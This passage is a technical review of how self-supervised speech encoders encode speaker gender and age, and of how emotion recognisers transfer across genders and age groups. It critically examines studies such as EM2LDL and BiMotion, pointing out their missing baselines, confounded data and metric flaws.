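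A self-supervised encoder receives no pitch measurement, but it could make a similar adjustment. A pitch of 200 hertz suggests an agitated man if the formant spacing is 1,022 hertz, and a calm woman if it is 1,182. Information about the speaker therefore helps a system recognise emotion, and removing all of it could make the system worse. In a cross-group test, however, a classifier head trained only on men has no examples from which to learn the adjustment for women.

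### What researchers can read from the encoder

Researchers test what an encoder's vectors contain by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a trait such as gender from the frozen encoder's averaged vectors. If the probe does well on new speakers, the vectors contain information about that trait in a form a simple classifier can use.

Gender is very easy to predict from the embeddings of self-supervised models. *VoxKnesset* (Marmor, Zulti and colleagues, 2026) assembled 2,300 hours of Hebrew speech from 393 members of the Israeli parliament. A linear probe on WavLM-Large predicted gender with 99.9% accuracy, while always guessing the more common gender would score 86%. *Demographic Attributes Prediction from Speech Using WavLM Embeddings* (Yang, Thebaud and Dehak, 2025) reached 99.8% on celebrity interviews with the smaller WavLM Base+. Accuracy was only about 91% on Common Voice,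 a collection of volunteer recordings, perhaps because the volunteers report their own gender and some entries are wrong.

Age can also be predicted from the vectors, but less precisely. On VoxKnesset the average error was 6.3 years, and it rose to only 7.6 when the probe was trained on three other corpora, two of them in English. Marmor and colleagues also applied their age model to recordings of the same politicians made years apart. Its estimates rose by only one or two years regardless of the time between recordings, even when it was more than a decade. The model had apparently learned differences between older and younger people, not all of which come from the ageing of a voice. A different model, trained on pairs of recordings of the same person, estimated a gap of about 8.5 years from WavLM vectors when the true gap was 14. This suggests that the vectors contain some signal of ageing,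 although changes in the parliament's recording equipment over 16 years may account for part of it.

Results for the other encoders are similar. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) probed large HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 models fine-tuned for speech recognition. On Common Voice, the best macro-F1 for gender was 0.94 for HuBERT and 0.92 for wav2vec 2.0. For five age bands, it was 0.38 and 0.35, compared with about 0.20 for random guessing.

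Individual identity is also easy to recover from the vectors, which can distort a test for group traits. In *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that could identify one speaker among more than a thousand almost without error. Their first probes for group traits had memorised which training speakers belonged to which group, and did much worse on new speakers. After they added a training penalty that stopped the probe from using speaker identity, gender was still easy to detect, and age could be detected, but far from perfectly.

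### Trait layers and emotion layers

Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, probed every layer of 11 models for several properties of a recording. The layers that worked best in six of those models were as follows, with 0 for the output of the convolutional layers:

| Encoder | Transformer layers | Speaker | Gender | Pitch | Speaking rate | Emotion |
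|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 12 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| HuBERT Base | 12 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| WavLM Base | 12 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 24 | 19 | 19 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| HuBERT Large | 24 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 24 | 13 |
| WavLM Large | 24 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 20 | 10 |

Except in wav2vec 2.0 Large, information about gender peaks in the first third of the network, and information about emotion peaks later, usually around the middle. Speaking rate, which takes more than a few frames to judge, peaks later than pitch in every model. *INSPIRE* (2026), a benchmark for searching collections of speech, supports the finding that speaker traits peak early. The lower to middle layers of HuBERT-Large and WavLM-Large gave the best results in its searches that depended on the speaker.

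Any layer that is good for emotion also contains the speaker's gender, so taking emotion features from a middle layer does not remove gender information. Chiu and colleagues found that gender accuracy stays high in all layers, and the "best" layer is only slightly better than the others. Marmor and colleagues got their 99.9% accuracy from WavLM's last layer.

The emotion column is less reliable than the gender column. At least 84% of the recordings came from two corpora of ordinary read speech, which the dataset labels entirely as neutral, and all the emotional recordings came from five other corpora, so a probe could score well partly by recognising the corpus. The same speakers also appeared in the training and validation data. The validation accuracies of 92% to 96% are therefore a poor guide to how well an emotion recogniser using these layers would work on new speakers.

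Other evidence suggests that identity and emotion share some of the same features. *You're Not You When You're Angry* (Aldeneh and Mower Provost, 2021) tested vectors from a network that was trained only to tell speakers apart and was not self-supervised. Emotional speech moved a person's vectors further from their neutral position than a change of wording did. Emotion classifiers built on these vectors also beat classifiers built on standard acoustic features, especially on unfamiliar corpora.

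### Readable does not mean used

All these probes establish that the encoder's vectors contain gender and age. That an emotion classifier relies on them is an inference, and simple algebra shows what is missing. Suppose a linear head computes its anger score as $w \cdot v + b$, where $v$ is the averaged vector from the encoder and $w$ is a list of learned weights. If calm women's vectors differ from calm men's by $\delta$ on average, the head's anger score for calm women differs from its score for calm men by

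$$w \cdot \delta$$

Successful gender probes show that $\delta$ is not zero, but they do not measure $w$, and the score changes only if $w$ has some weight along $\delta$. Single-gender training still gives reason to expect errors. If the training speakers are all men, the vectors vary little along $\delta$, so the emotion labels barely constrain the weight in that direction. Whatever weight the head ends up with there then adds an error to women's scores.

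Bourrel and colleagues tested directly whether changing a trait that a probe can read from a speech recognition model also changes the model's transcripts. They added a fixed vector to one layer's output to push recordings from one group towards another. In wav2vec 2.0, this raised the share of men's recordings that the probe classed as female from 8% to almost 100% at the next layer, but the word error rate hardly changed, from 36.8% to 36.9%. Across 22 such tests with different models, layers and groups, no push lowered a group's error rate by more than 0.7 percentage points. The result may well differ for emotion recognition, where pitch matters more, so the test would have to be repeated on an emotion classifier.

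Fine-tuning can change how much information about gender and age a model keeps, depending on the task. Herron and colleagues found that training an encoder to recognise words made gender and age much harder to read from its later layers, while dialect remained readable. Training it to recognise speakers often made gender and age easier to read than in the original model. Fine-tuning for emotion might remove these traits or preserve them, but there is some reason to expect them to survive, since knowing the speaker's gender helps to interpret pitch.

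### Who speaks in the pretraining data

The mix of speakers in the unlabelled audio could affect an encoder in at least two ways. HuBERT's first training targets are clusters of short sounds. If nearly all the speakers were men, most of the clusters would distinguish among men's sounds, and women's vowels would share the rest. The training loss is also an average over all hidden frames, so large errors on a rare kind of voice would hardly affect it. Either way, the encoder would produce less informative vectors for the rare group before anyone trained an emotion classifier.

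*Don't speak too fast* (Meng, Chou and colleagues, 2021), an early experiment, found that the gender mix of the pretraining speech made little difference to emotion accuracy, even when men and women were scored separately. It pretrained two small models, TERA and APC, on 100-hour sets of audiobooks with speakers ranging from all female to all male, using three random samples for each mix, and then trained a linear emotion classifier on IEMOCAP. Speaker identification was more sensitive to the mix. Its accuracy on women dropped quickly as the share of male speech grew, though the gap closed when women's speech made up just 10% to 20% of the data. The speed of the speech affected emotion accuracy more than the speakers' gender did. Pretraining on audio played at double speed lowered emotion accuracy by 2.1 points for TERA and 2.5 for APC.

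This is less reassuring than it looks. Both models had only three layers and, with ordinary pretraining data, scored between 54% and 57%, well below current encoders. The emotion classifier was also trained on labelled speech from both men and women, so it could learn to compensate for an unbalanced encoder in a way that a classifier trained on one gender could not.

*A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems* (Boito et al., 2022) made a similar comparison with wav2vec 2.0 itself, pretraining it on French speech from women only, men only or both. The study tested speech recognition and translation, not emotion recognition. Models pretrained on one gender were less accurate overall after fine-tuning for speech recognition, but the relative gap between female and male test speakers changed little with the pretraining mix.

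Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, trained a separate linear decoder on every layer of seven self-supervised models and of Whisper's encoder to find where differences between groups begin. They tested speaker identification and speech recognition, but not emotion recognition. Differences appeared from the first transformer layers in both tasks. The early layers identified speakers most accurately and treated groups most equally, and women and children fell behind as accuracy declined in later layers. In speech recognition, however, the layers with the fewest errors had nearly the largest differences between groups. Recognition was worst for children and non-native speakers, and similar for men and women across all layers.

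Fine-tuning for speech recognition reduced errors overall but left the differences between groups about as large as before. The same kind of fine-tuning also makes gender and age harder to detect. Together, these findings suggest that hiding a trait does not by itself make a system fair.

Encoders pretrained on many languages, or on French alone, showed the same pattern when tested on English. The researchers conclude that some speakers are probably harder to model whatever the pretraining data. But the pattern could also arise because all of the pretraining collections probably contain far more adults than children. Adults over 41 had the lowest error rates in both tasks, but that group combines people in their forties with people in their eighties, so the result may not hold for the oldest speakers.

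A classifier can do poorly on one group for two reasons. The group's vectors may be displaced, so that a classifier trained on other people draws its boundaries in the wrong place, or they may be more scattered, so that no boundary works well. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes for phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*. Training on one group alone sometimes helped that group, which suggests displacement. But the same groups usually had the worst results whatever the training data, and the researchers judged scatter to be the bigger problem.

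In a cross-group test, displacement lowers the score below the target baseline, because a classifier trained on the target group would place its boundaries correctly. Scatter lowers the target baseline too, so the drop may be small even when the group gets poor results. For phonemes, the difference was under 1% between men and women in all six models tested, and 2.7% to 4.2% between adults and children. The gender difference could be larger for emotion, because English phonemes depend little on pitch.

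## Training on one gender and testing on the other

Li and colleagues, who published the EM2LDL corpus in November 2025, ran the most direct recent test of gender transfer. They trained a classifier on men's speech and tested it on women's, then did the reverse, with each of ten speech encoders. With most encoders, the classifier scored slightly better when trained on men and tested on women. The study has no baselines trained and tested on the same gender, so it cannot establish how much of either score is due to the change of gender.

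### The EM2LDL corpus

EM2LDL has 3,998 recordings of 231 speakers, about four hours in total. Li and colleagues took them from videos on the Chinese platforms Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Youku and iQIYI, looking for sentences in which the speaker switches languages. Cantonese mixed with English makes up 63% of the recordings, and most of the rest mix Mandarin with English. The average recording lasts 3.6 seconds.

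Twenty raters listened to every recording and marked all the emotions they heard on a list of 32, which was based on a diagram known as Plutchik's wheel. An emotion's share of the label distribution is its number of marks divided by all the marks for that recording. If 12 raters mark joy, 8 mark serenity, 5 mark interest and nobody marks anything else, the shares are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20. Real labels are more spread out, with an average of 9.25 emotions per recording. At least one rater marked serenity in 3,962 of the 3,998 recordings, but grief in only 446. The raters were 19 to 25 years old and 13 of them were men, so the labels reflect how a fairly narrow group of listeners hears emotion.

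The corpus has nearly as many men (108) as women (123), but the men supplied 1,022 recordings and the women 2,976. One speaker supplied 864 recordings, and Li and colleagues do not give that person's gender. Those recordings would be 29% of the women's data if the speaker is a woman, or 85% of the men's if the speaker is a man. The speaker is probably a woman, since otherwise the other 107 men would have about one and a half recordings each. If so, one woman supplied more than a quarter of the recordings used to test the model trained on men.

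### Encoders, classifier and loss

Li and colleagues compared Chinese versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, English versions of HuBERT and WavLM, and Whisper, each in a smaller and a larger size. Whisper is not self-supervised, and the model they call HuBERT-large-EN is only partly so, because its developers had already fine-tuned it to transcribe English audiobooks.

They used the encoders only to extract features. For each recording, they averaged the encoder's frames into one vector $h$ and passed it through a single linear layer with 32 outputs:

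$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The softmax turns the outputs into positive shares that add up to 1. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, the layer has 32,800 weights to learn. Training minimised the KL divergence between the raters' distribution $y$ and the prediction $\hat p$, plus a small penalty for low cosine similarity:

$$L = D(y \,\|\, \hat p) + 0.1\,\bigl(1 - \cos(y, \hat p)\bigr)$$

Such a simple classifier makes it easier to attribute differences in the scores to the encoders. It also means that the encoder must make any adjustment for the speaker. A linear layer adds up separate contributions from the numbers in the vector, so it cannot treat a pitch of 200 hertz as calm in one voice and agitated in another unless the encoder has already combined pitch with other features of the voice. A larger classifier head or a fine-tuned encoder might transfer better or worse than these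 results suggest.

### Scores in both directions

Li and colleagues trained the male-to-female models on all the men's recordings and tested them on all the women's, and reversed this for the female-to-male models. For comparison, they also split the whole corpus by speaker, with 70% of speakers for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, so that the training and test sets both included men and women. In the table, M→F means male to female. Lower values are better for KL divergence and for Clark distance (explained below), and higher values are better for cosine similarity.

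| Encoder | KL, mixed split | KL, M→F | KL, F→M | Cosine, M→F | Cosine, F→M | Clark, M→F | Clark, F→M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-base-CN | 0.849 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.794 | 0.759 | 5.005 | 4.993 |
| HuBERT-large-CN | 0.854 | 0.880 | 0.905 | 0.793 | 0.758 | 5.010 | 4.982 |
| Wav2vec2-base-CN | 0.848 | 0.917 | 0.908 | 0.785 | 0.757 | 4.967 | 4.999 |
| Wav2vec2-large-CN | 0.848 | 0.883 | 0.903 | 0.793 | 0.760 | 5.013 | 4.985 |
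| WavLM-base-EN | 0.852 | 0.883 | 0.904 | 0.793 | 0.759 | 5.005 | 4.985 |
| WavLM-large-EN | 0.848 | 0.880 | 0.905 | 0.794 | 0.758 | 5.009 | 5.001 |
| HuBERT-base-EN | 0.850 | 0.880 | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.753 | 5.010 | 5.003 |
| HuBERT-large-EN | 0.846 | 0.884 | 0.899 | 0.792 | 0.761 | 5.019 | 4.980 |
| Whisper-Base | 0.856 | 1.045 | 0.909 | 0.694 | 0.758 | 4.956 | 4.988 |
| Whisper-Large-v3 | 0.849 | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.781 | 0.758 | 4.975 | 4.997 |

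Every encoder has a higher KL divergence in both cross-gender tests than on the mixed split. For HuBERT-large-EN, the best encoder on the mixed split, the divergence rises from 0.846 to 0.884 (about 4%) with training on male speech and testing on female speech, and to 0.899 (about 6%) with the genders swapped.

Seven of the ten encoders have a lower KL divergence when trained on male speech and tested on female speech than in the reverse direction, by 0.016 to 0.031. The exceptions are Whisper-Large-v3, whose two results are almost equal, Wav2vec2-base-CN and Whisper-Base. Whisper-Base has by far the largest gap, with 1.045 from male to female and 0.909 from female to male. This gap is large enough to make the averages across encoders nearly equal, at 0.904 from male to female and 0.905 from female to male.

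Li and colleagues suggest that Whisper-Base does badly because it was trained to transcribe speech, or because it is small. But it scores close to the other encoders on the mixed split and when trained on women, so neither property explains why it fails only when trained on men. The classifier trained on men may not have finished learning. Training used batches of 16 recordings and at most 50 passes through the data, which allows about 3,200 updates with the men's recordings and 9,300 with the women's. An untrained classifier gives all 32 emotions roughly equal shares. Equal shares would score at least 1.24 on average across the corpus (the natural logarithm of 32/9.25), and Whisper-Base's 1.045 lies between that and the other encoders' scores. If so, Whisper-Base's poor result has more to do with the amount of training than with gender.

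The scores give little support for the study's conclusion that the English HuBERT models generalise better across genders than encoders pretrained on Chinese. When models are trained on male speech and tested on female speech, the smaller Chinese HuBERT has the lowest KL divergence of all, and the larger Chinese HuBERT also beats its English counterpart. In the other direction, the Chinese version is better at the smaller size and the English version at the larger. The differences are mostly well under 0.01, and Li and colleagues tested for statistical significance only on the mixed split.

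The study does not give a baseline score for a system that ignores the audio and always predicts the average label distribution, which would help to interpret these numbers. On the mixed split, the best and worst encoders differ by only 0.010 in KL divergence, and nearly every label includes serenity, so much of what the classifiers learned may be which emotions are common in the corpus. Some of the drop in performance across genders could then come from label shift, since Li and colleagues did not match the mix of emotions in the men's and women's recordings.

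### Where the measures disagree

Cosine similarity is better in the male-to-female direction for nine of the ten encoders, an even more consistent pattern than with KL divergence. The two measures favour different directions for Wav2vec2-base-CN and, narrowly, for Whisper-Large-v3. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the emotions with the largest shares, while KL divergence rises steeply when a model gives very little weight to an emotion that raters heard. A model can therefore get the dominant emotions about right and still have a poor KL score.

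Clark distance ranks the two directions the opposite way from KL divergence for all ten encoders. It adds up relative errors over the 32 emotions:

$$\mathrm{Clark} = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{32} \left(\frac{y_c - \hat p_c}{y_c + \hat p_c}\right)^2}$$

If no rater heard an emotion, $y_c$ is zero and the fraction is −1, however small the predicted share. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so each unheard emotion adds a full 1 to the sum. The average recording has 32 − 9.25 = 22.75 unheard emotions, which gives a distance of about 4.77 before counting any error on the emotions that raters did hear. The scores in the table run from 4.96 to 5.02, so this fixed amount makes up most of each score.

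The fixed amount also depends on how many emotions the raters marked, which may differ between the men's and women's recordings. If they marked an extra quarter of an emotion per recording on average, Clark distance would fall by roughly 0.02, about as much as the typical difference between the two directions. Comparing the directions by Clark distance is therefore close to meaningless. For example, Whisper-Base's male-to-female model has the worst KL divergence and cosine similarity of all the cross-gender models, but the best Clark distance.

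Li and colleagues report three more measures. Two of them, Chebyshev distance (the largest error on any one emotion) and intersection (how much the two distributions overlap), favour male to female in the same seven encoders as KL divergence. The third, Canberra distance, reverses the ranking for all ten encoders, but it adds up relative errors and so has the same flaw as Clark distance. The measures that respond to the model's predictions mostly agree, so the general pattern does not depend on the choice of KL divergence.

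### Why the missing baselines matter

The two cross-gender scores come from different test speakers, so a lower KL divergence when training on men and testing on women could mean that men's speech is better training data, or only that women's emotions are easier for any model to predict. Li and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and suggest that women's pitch varies more.

The target drop would separate these possibilities. With m for men, f for women and P for KL divergence, the difference between the two target drops is

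$$D_{\text{target}}(f \to m) - D_{\text{target}}(m \to f) = \bigl[P(f,m) - P(m,f)\bigr] - \bigl[P(m,m) - P(f,f)\bigr]$$

With HuBERT-large-EN, training on men and testing on women gives a score 0.0155 better than the reverse. The shift from male to female could still reduce performance more, if a model trained and tested on men scored worse than one trained and tested on women by more than 0.0155. Nobody ran those within-gender tests, but a gap that large is quite possible because a model trained on men would have only a third as much data to learn from.

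The mixed split cannot replace the missing baselines. If its training speakers have a typical number of recordings, the mixed models train on about 2,800 recordings, nearly three times as many as the male-to-female models. The female-to-male models have about as much data as the mixed models, so that comparison is fairer. But the mixed test set includes women, and if men are harder to predict, the female-to-male score would be worse than the mixed score even without a demographic shift.

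Both problems would have been easy to fix. Li and colleagues could have trained on a random 1,022 of the women's recordings, limited the dominant speaker to a few dozen recordings, and held out some speakers of each gender for within-group tests. The corpus is public, so others can still do this. Li and colleagues also trained on one age group and tested on the other, and that test has the same design problems.

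### Earlier experiments

Well before self-supervised models became common, researchers were asking whether emotion recognisers should be trained separately for men and women. *On the Effects of Speaker Gender in Emotion Recognition Training Data* (Xu, Meyer and Fingscheidt, 2018) varied the gender of both the training and the test speakers. Single-gender models did well on new recordings of the same gender, as expected. A mixed model did about as well on average, although it was trained on only about half of the men's data and half of the women's.

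The results differed by gender, which the average does not show. The mixed model recognised women's emotions better than the model trained only on women did. Xu and colleagues tentatively suggest that women may express emotions in more varied ways than men. If a mixed model works better for women, the female-only target baseline is not the best score available for them, and measuring the drop from it understates how much worse a male-trained model performs on women.

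#### Studies that pool the genders

Some papers use "cross-gender" for experiments that don't train on one gender and test on the other. Dair, Donovan and O'Reilly (2021), in *Linguistic and Gender Variation in Speech Emotion Recognition using Spectral Features*, replaced labels such as "anger" with "male anger" and "female anger" and trained a convolutional network on both genders together. On the German corpus EMO-DB, its F1 for anger was 0.95 for men and 0.78 for women. This is a gap between genders within one model, from a corpus of ten speakers.

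Costantini, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022), in *The Emotion Probe*, also trained and tested on men and women together in their "cross-gender" task. They used Emofilm, a set of 1,115 clips from 43 English-language films and their Italian and Spanish dubbed versions, with 207 speakers and five emotions. Their best classifier was a small neural network that used selected acoustic measurements instead of a self-supervised encoder. Its accuracy fell whenever they combined groups:

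| Data used for training and testing | Clips | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One language, one gender | 165–223 | 95.5% |
| Two languages, one gender | 347–401 | 87.9% |
| One language, both genders | 343–413 | 83.6% |
| Three languages, one gender | 537–578 | 82.8% |
| Three languages, both genders | 1,115 | 67.3% |

Combining the genders reduced performance more than combining two languages did, and Costantini and colleagues infer that men and women differ more in how they express emotion than speakers of different European languages do. The experiment cannot support so strong a conclusion. They did not train any model on one gender and test it on the other, so the experiment measures how hard a combined task is and provides little evidence about what happens to a group missing from the training data.

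Much of the pattern also has a simpler explanation in how the classifier's measurements were chosen. Accuracy falls steadily as the number of clips rises, although more data normally helps. The classifier used around 150 to 215 measurements, chosen from 6,139 for how well they separated the emotions. Costantini and colleagues appear to have chosen them using all the clips in each task, including those later used for testing. With so many candidates and only about 200 clips, some measurements will match the emotion labels by chance, including in the test clips. This inflates accuracy more when there are fewer clips. The fairest comparison is between the two rows with about 350 to 400 clips, where the extra drop from combining genders is only 4.3 points. Costantini and colleagues also don't mention keeping each speaker's clips in either the training set or the test set, a precaution that lowered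 the accuracy of every model that Baah-Mensah and Owusu audited.

#### One-way transfer with self-supervised models

A competition in the same year did require transfer between genders, though only from women to men. In *The ACM Multimedia 2022 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge*, Schuller, Bergler and colleagues (2022) set a task on non-verbal vocalisations, which are wordless sounds such as screams and laughs. Entrants could train only on recordings of women, and the test recordings were all of men. The six categories were achievement, anger, fear, pain, pleasure and surprise.

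*Transformer-based Non-Verbal Emotion Recognition* (Vaiani, Koudounas and colleagues, 2022) used fine-tuned versions of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. Without any altered training audio, the model reached a UAR of 45.9% on women, the gender it was trained on, and 28.5% on men. Guessing would get 16.7%, so the 17.4-point drop removes about 60% of the model's advantage over guessing. This loss appears much larger than any in EM2LDL, although the two studies use different measures and very different sounds. Without words or sentence melody, a classifier may rely more on pitch and voice quality, which differ a lot between men and women.

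The 17.4 points do not isolate the effect of the gender shift either. The men's vocalisations may be harder to classify, and the competition had no model trained on men to serve as a baseline. Vaiani and colleagues also used the women's recordings to choose between versions of their model, which probably makes the women's score a little too high. Comparing models on the same men avoids the problem of different test speakers. The organisers' baseline scored only 39.8% on women, but on men it beat every version that Vaiani and colleagues submitted. The model that is best on the source group may therefore be a poor choice for the target group.

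### Skewed training data in recent work

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained one self-supervised SER model on men's speech and another on an equal amount of women's speech from IEMOCAP, CREMA-D or MSP-Podcast, then tested each on the other gender. Recent studies on these corpora skew the gender mix in the training data instead of removing one gender.

Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *EMO-Debias*, went furthest in this direction. They trained a small classifier head on frozen encoders, using training data with gender ratios from 1:1 to 1:40, and left the test sets unchanged. They measured unfairness as the root mean square, across emotions, of the difference between men's and women's recall. With WavLM, this recall gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.10 to 0.31 on CREMA-D as the ratio went from 1:1 to 1:40. Macro-F1 changed little, from 0.41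 to 0.42 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.68 to 0.64 on CREMA-D, so a developer who checked only overall performance would have missed most of the increase in unfairness.

The 1:40 condition differs from training on a single gender because its skew runs in different directions for different emotions. At 1:20, the MSP-Podcast training data has 3,357 angry recordings of men and 167 of women, but 2,051 sad recordings of women and 102 of men. The model is trained on plenty of speech from both genders and can learn a false association of male voices with anger and female voices with sadness. A model trained only on men cannot learn this association, because gender is the same in all its training data. Its errors come from having no examples of how women sound when angry or sad.

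*CO-VADA* (2025) and *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) use the same kind of skew, at about 1:20, so neither fills the gap.

CREMA-D would suit a balanced test. Its 48 men and 43 women all perform the same 12 sentences, in six emotions, and each actor has about 80 recordings. Leaving out five of the men would give two groups of 43 speakers with about 3,500 recordings each, matched closely in wording and recording conditions. Researchers could rotate the test speakers within each group, train every model on the same number of speakers, and test all four combinations of training and test gender. The speech is acted, so the results might not carry over to ordinary conversation, but they would show how much performance drops in each direction without the differences in data size that affect EM2LDL.

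## Training on one age group and testing on another

Cahyawijaya and colleagues ran the fullest test of age transfer in 2023, which includes the within-group baselines that EM2LDL lacks. They built their benchmark, BiMotion, from six corpora and fine-tuned a separate model on each of four groups: older and younger English speakers, and older and younger Mandarin speakers. On every group, a model trained on the other age group did far worse than one trained on the group itself. But the design makes it hard to tell how much of that loss comes from age. Smaller studies have found anything from a steep drop to no detectable difference.

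### BiMotion

BiMotion draws the line between its age groups at 60. The recordings come from these corpora:

| Corpus | Language | Age group | Training recordings | Test recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | English | Older | 150 | 300 |
| ElderReact | English | Older | 615 | 353 |
| TESS | English | Older | 699 | 500 |
| CREMA-D | English | Younger | 5,000 | 1,200 |
| IEMOCAP | English | Younger | 7,500 | 1,500 |
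| ESD | English | Younger | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| TESS | English | Younger | 700 | 500 |
| CSED | Mandarin | Older | 200 | 400 |
| ESD | Mandarin | Younger | 15,000 | 1,500 |

The encoder was XLSR-53, a version of wav2vec 2.0 pretrained on speech in 53 languages, including English and Mandarin. Some recordings have more than one emotion label, so Cahyawijaya and colleagues treated each emotion as a separate yes-or-no decision. They calculated F1 for each emotion and averaged the results, weighting each emotion by its number of test recordings. Common emotions therefore count for more in this weighted F1 than in macro-F1.

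They tested each model on all four groups. Each row below is one test set, and the columns give the weighted F1 of models trained on different speakers:

| Test speakers | Trained on the same group | Same language, other age | Other language, same age | Other language, other age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, older | 55.1 | 40.4 | 14.5 | 27.5 |
| English, younger | 70.3 | 27.7 | 32.4 | 9.7 |
| Mandarin, older | 57.0 | 26.7 | 16.1 | 24.8 |
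| Mandarin, younger | 97.0 | 14.6 | 57.5 | 28.7 |

Training on younger English speakers and testing on older ones gave the best cross-age result, 40.4, about 15 points below the score of the model trained on older speakers. Cahyawijaya and colleagues conclude that recognising emotion in different age groups requires very distinct speech features.

Their own results give reason to doubt that age is the main obstacle. If it were, a model trained on the other language should do better when its training speakers match the test speakers in age. For older test speakers, the opposite happened. On older English speech, the model trained on younger Mandarin speakers scored 27.5 and the one trained on older Mandarin speakers scored 14.5. On older Mandarin speech, the model trained on younger English speakers scored 24.8 and the one trained on older English speakers scored 16.1. In both cases, the model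 trained on younger speakers had far more training data, which seems to have mattered more than age.

The Mandarin results are especially hard to interpret because the two age groups come from different corpora. A model trained on older Mandarin speakers scored 14.6 on younger Mandarin speakers, while a model trained on younger English speakers scored 57.5 on them. ESD supplies all the younger Mandarin speech and more than half of the younger English training data, so only the English model had trained on speech from the corpus it was tested on. The difference in scores is therefore not good evidence that a change of age does much more harm than a change of language.

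Cahyawijaya and colleagues also do not explain how they matched the emotion labels of the six corpora. If a test corpus includes an emotion that the training corpus lacks, the model will score zero for that emotion regardless of the speakers' ages.

#### One actress in the English baseline

The English comparison is better because CREMA-D and TESS contain both age groups. But TESS has only one actress in each age group. The older actress supplies 699 of the 1,464 older English training recordings and 500 of the 1,153 test recordings, so 43% of the test behind the within-group score of 55.1 uses a voice from the training data. The model trained on younger speakers, which scores 40.4 on the same test, had no recordings of her in its training data. Part of the difference between the two scores is therefore the usual drop for a speaker absent from training.

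The older age group in CREMA-D probably has a milder version of this problem. It contains 492 recordings by six actors, an average of 82 each. BiMotion's validation set has 42 of these recordings, about half the average for one actor, so at least one actor must appear in more than one set.

### Adding the other age group to the training data

Younger speech turned out to be much more useful as a supplement than as a replacement. Cahyawijaya and colleagues trained further models on each group's own recordings plus those of other groups:

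| Test speakers | Own group only | Plus the other age group | Plus the other language | Plus all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, older | 55.1 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 68.1 |
| English, younger | 70.3 | 75.5 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| Mandarin, older | 57.0 | 59.9 | 54.8 | 52.2 |
| Mandarin, younger | 97.0 | 97.0 | 95.8 | 97.4 |

Adding younger English speakers to the training data raised the score on older ones from 55.1 to 67.0. Younger voices must therefore carry much information about how older people express emotion, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two groups need very distinct features. Both sets of results fit a more modest interpretation, that the groups share many cues but the model needs some older speakers to learn how those cues sound in older voices. A developer with a few hundred recordings of older people should therefore probably not train on those alone.

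Cahyawijaya and colleagues projected the model's features onto a two-dimensional map to explain the gain. When they added Mandarin speech from younger speakers, the training recordings covered more of the area where the older speakers' test recordings fell. Such a map discards most of the information in the features, so it illustrates the explanation but is a weak test of it.

The smaller changes in the table may be noise. Adding 1,464 recordings of older people to the 28,200 of younger English speakers is an increase of only 5%, but the score on younger speakers rose by 5.2 points. Either the older recordings are unusually informative or scores vary a good deal between training runs. The paper gives only one score for each condition, so this variation can't be estimated. The Mandarin gain of 2.9 points is based on 400 test recordings, for which the standard error is roughly 2.5 points before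 allowing for repeated speakers. The paper also reports that adding all groups improved the score on younger English speakers by about 17 points, but its table shows a gain of 7.

Adding more languages as well as ages lowered the score for older Mandarin speakers to 52.2. Cahyawijaya and colleagues suspect that the added recordings, which vastly outnumber the original 200, made the model fit this group less well. Language also affected scores in a separate test on Cantonese speech by 11 adults, where adding Mandarin recordings raised the score from 45.3 to 51.6 and adding English ones lowered it to 43.6.

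### EM2LDL's age test

Li and colleagues repeated their gender experiment with age. They divided the speakers in EM2LDL into 117 people aged 15 to 35 and 114 people over 35, trained a linear classifier on one group's recordings and tested it on the other's. They again included no within-group baselines.

Training on the older group and testing on the younger gave worse results than the reverse. For Whisper-Base, KL divergence was 1.159 from older to younger and 0.964 from younger to older. Li and colleagues describe similar asymmetries in the other encoders but show those scores only in a chart. Results for the large English HuBERT and WavLM models changed little between the two directions, while those for Whisper-Base and the smaller Chinese wav2vec 2.0 model worsened most. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that younger people's speech covers a wider range of emotion or varies more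 acoustically. A model trained on it would then transfer better to the other age group than a model trained on older people's speech.

Another possible explanation is that some encoders need more training steps than the smaller group allows. This may also apply to the gender test, where Whisper-Base and the smaller Chinese wav2vec 2.0 model did worst when trained on men. The older group is even smaller, with 778 recordings against 3,220 for the younger group, so the classifier could make about 2,450 updates when trained on older speakers and about 10,000 when trained on younger ones. Whisper-Base's 1.159 is again not far from the score of an untrained classifier. If this is the reason, the large HuBERT and WavLM models are stable because it is easier to train a classifier on them, and not necessarily because they handle age better.

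The test also has little to do with old age. Pitch changes only slowly before 60, so people just above and just below 35 should sound much alike. The paper gives only the two age classes, so it is unclear how many of EM2LDL's speakers are over 60. The older-to-younger test also depends heavily on the corpus's one dominant speaker.

Li and colleagues consider the effect of age subtler than that of gender. That may be true of most encoders, but Whisper-Base's worst age score is well above its worst gender score of 1.045.

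### Older speakers of Italian

Researchers at the University of Milano-Bicocca have been trying to build an emotion recogniser for older Italians. Their systems pass acoustic measurements such as pitch, loudness and the shape of the spectrum to XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. Although they did not use self-supervised encoders, their results still allow a rough comparison between the effects of a change of age and a change of language.

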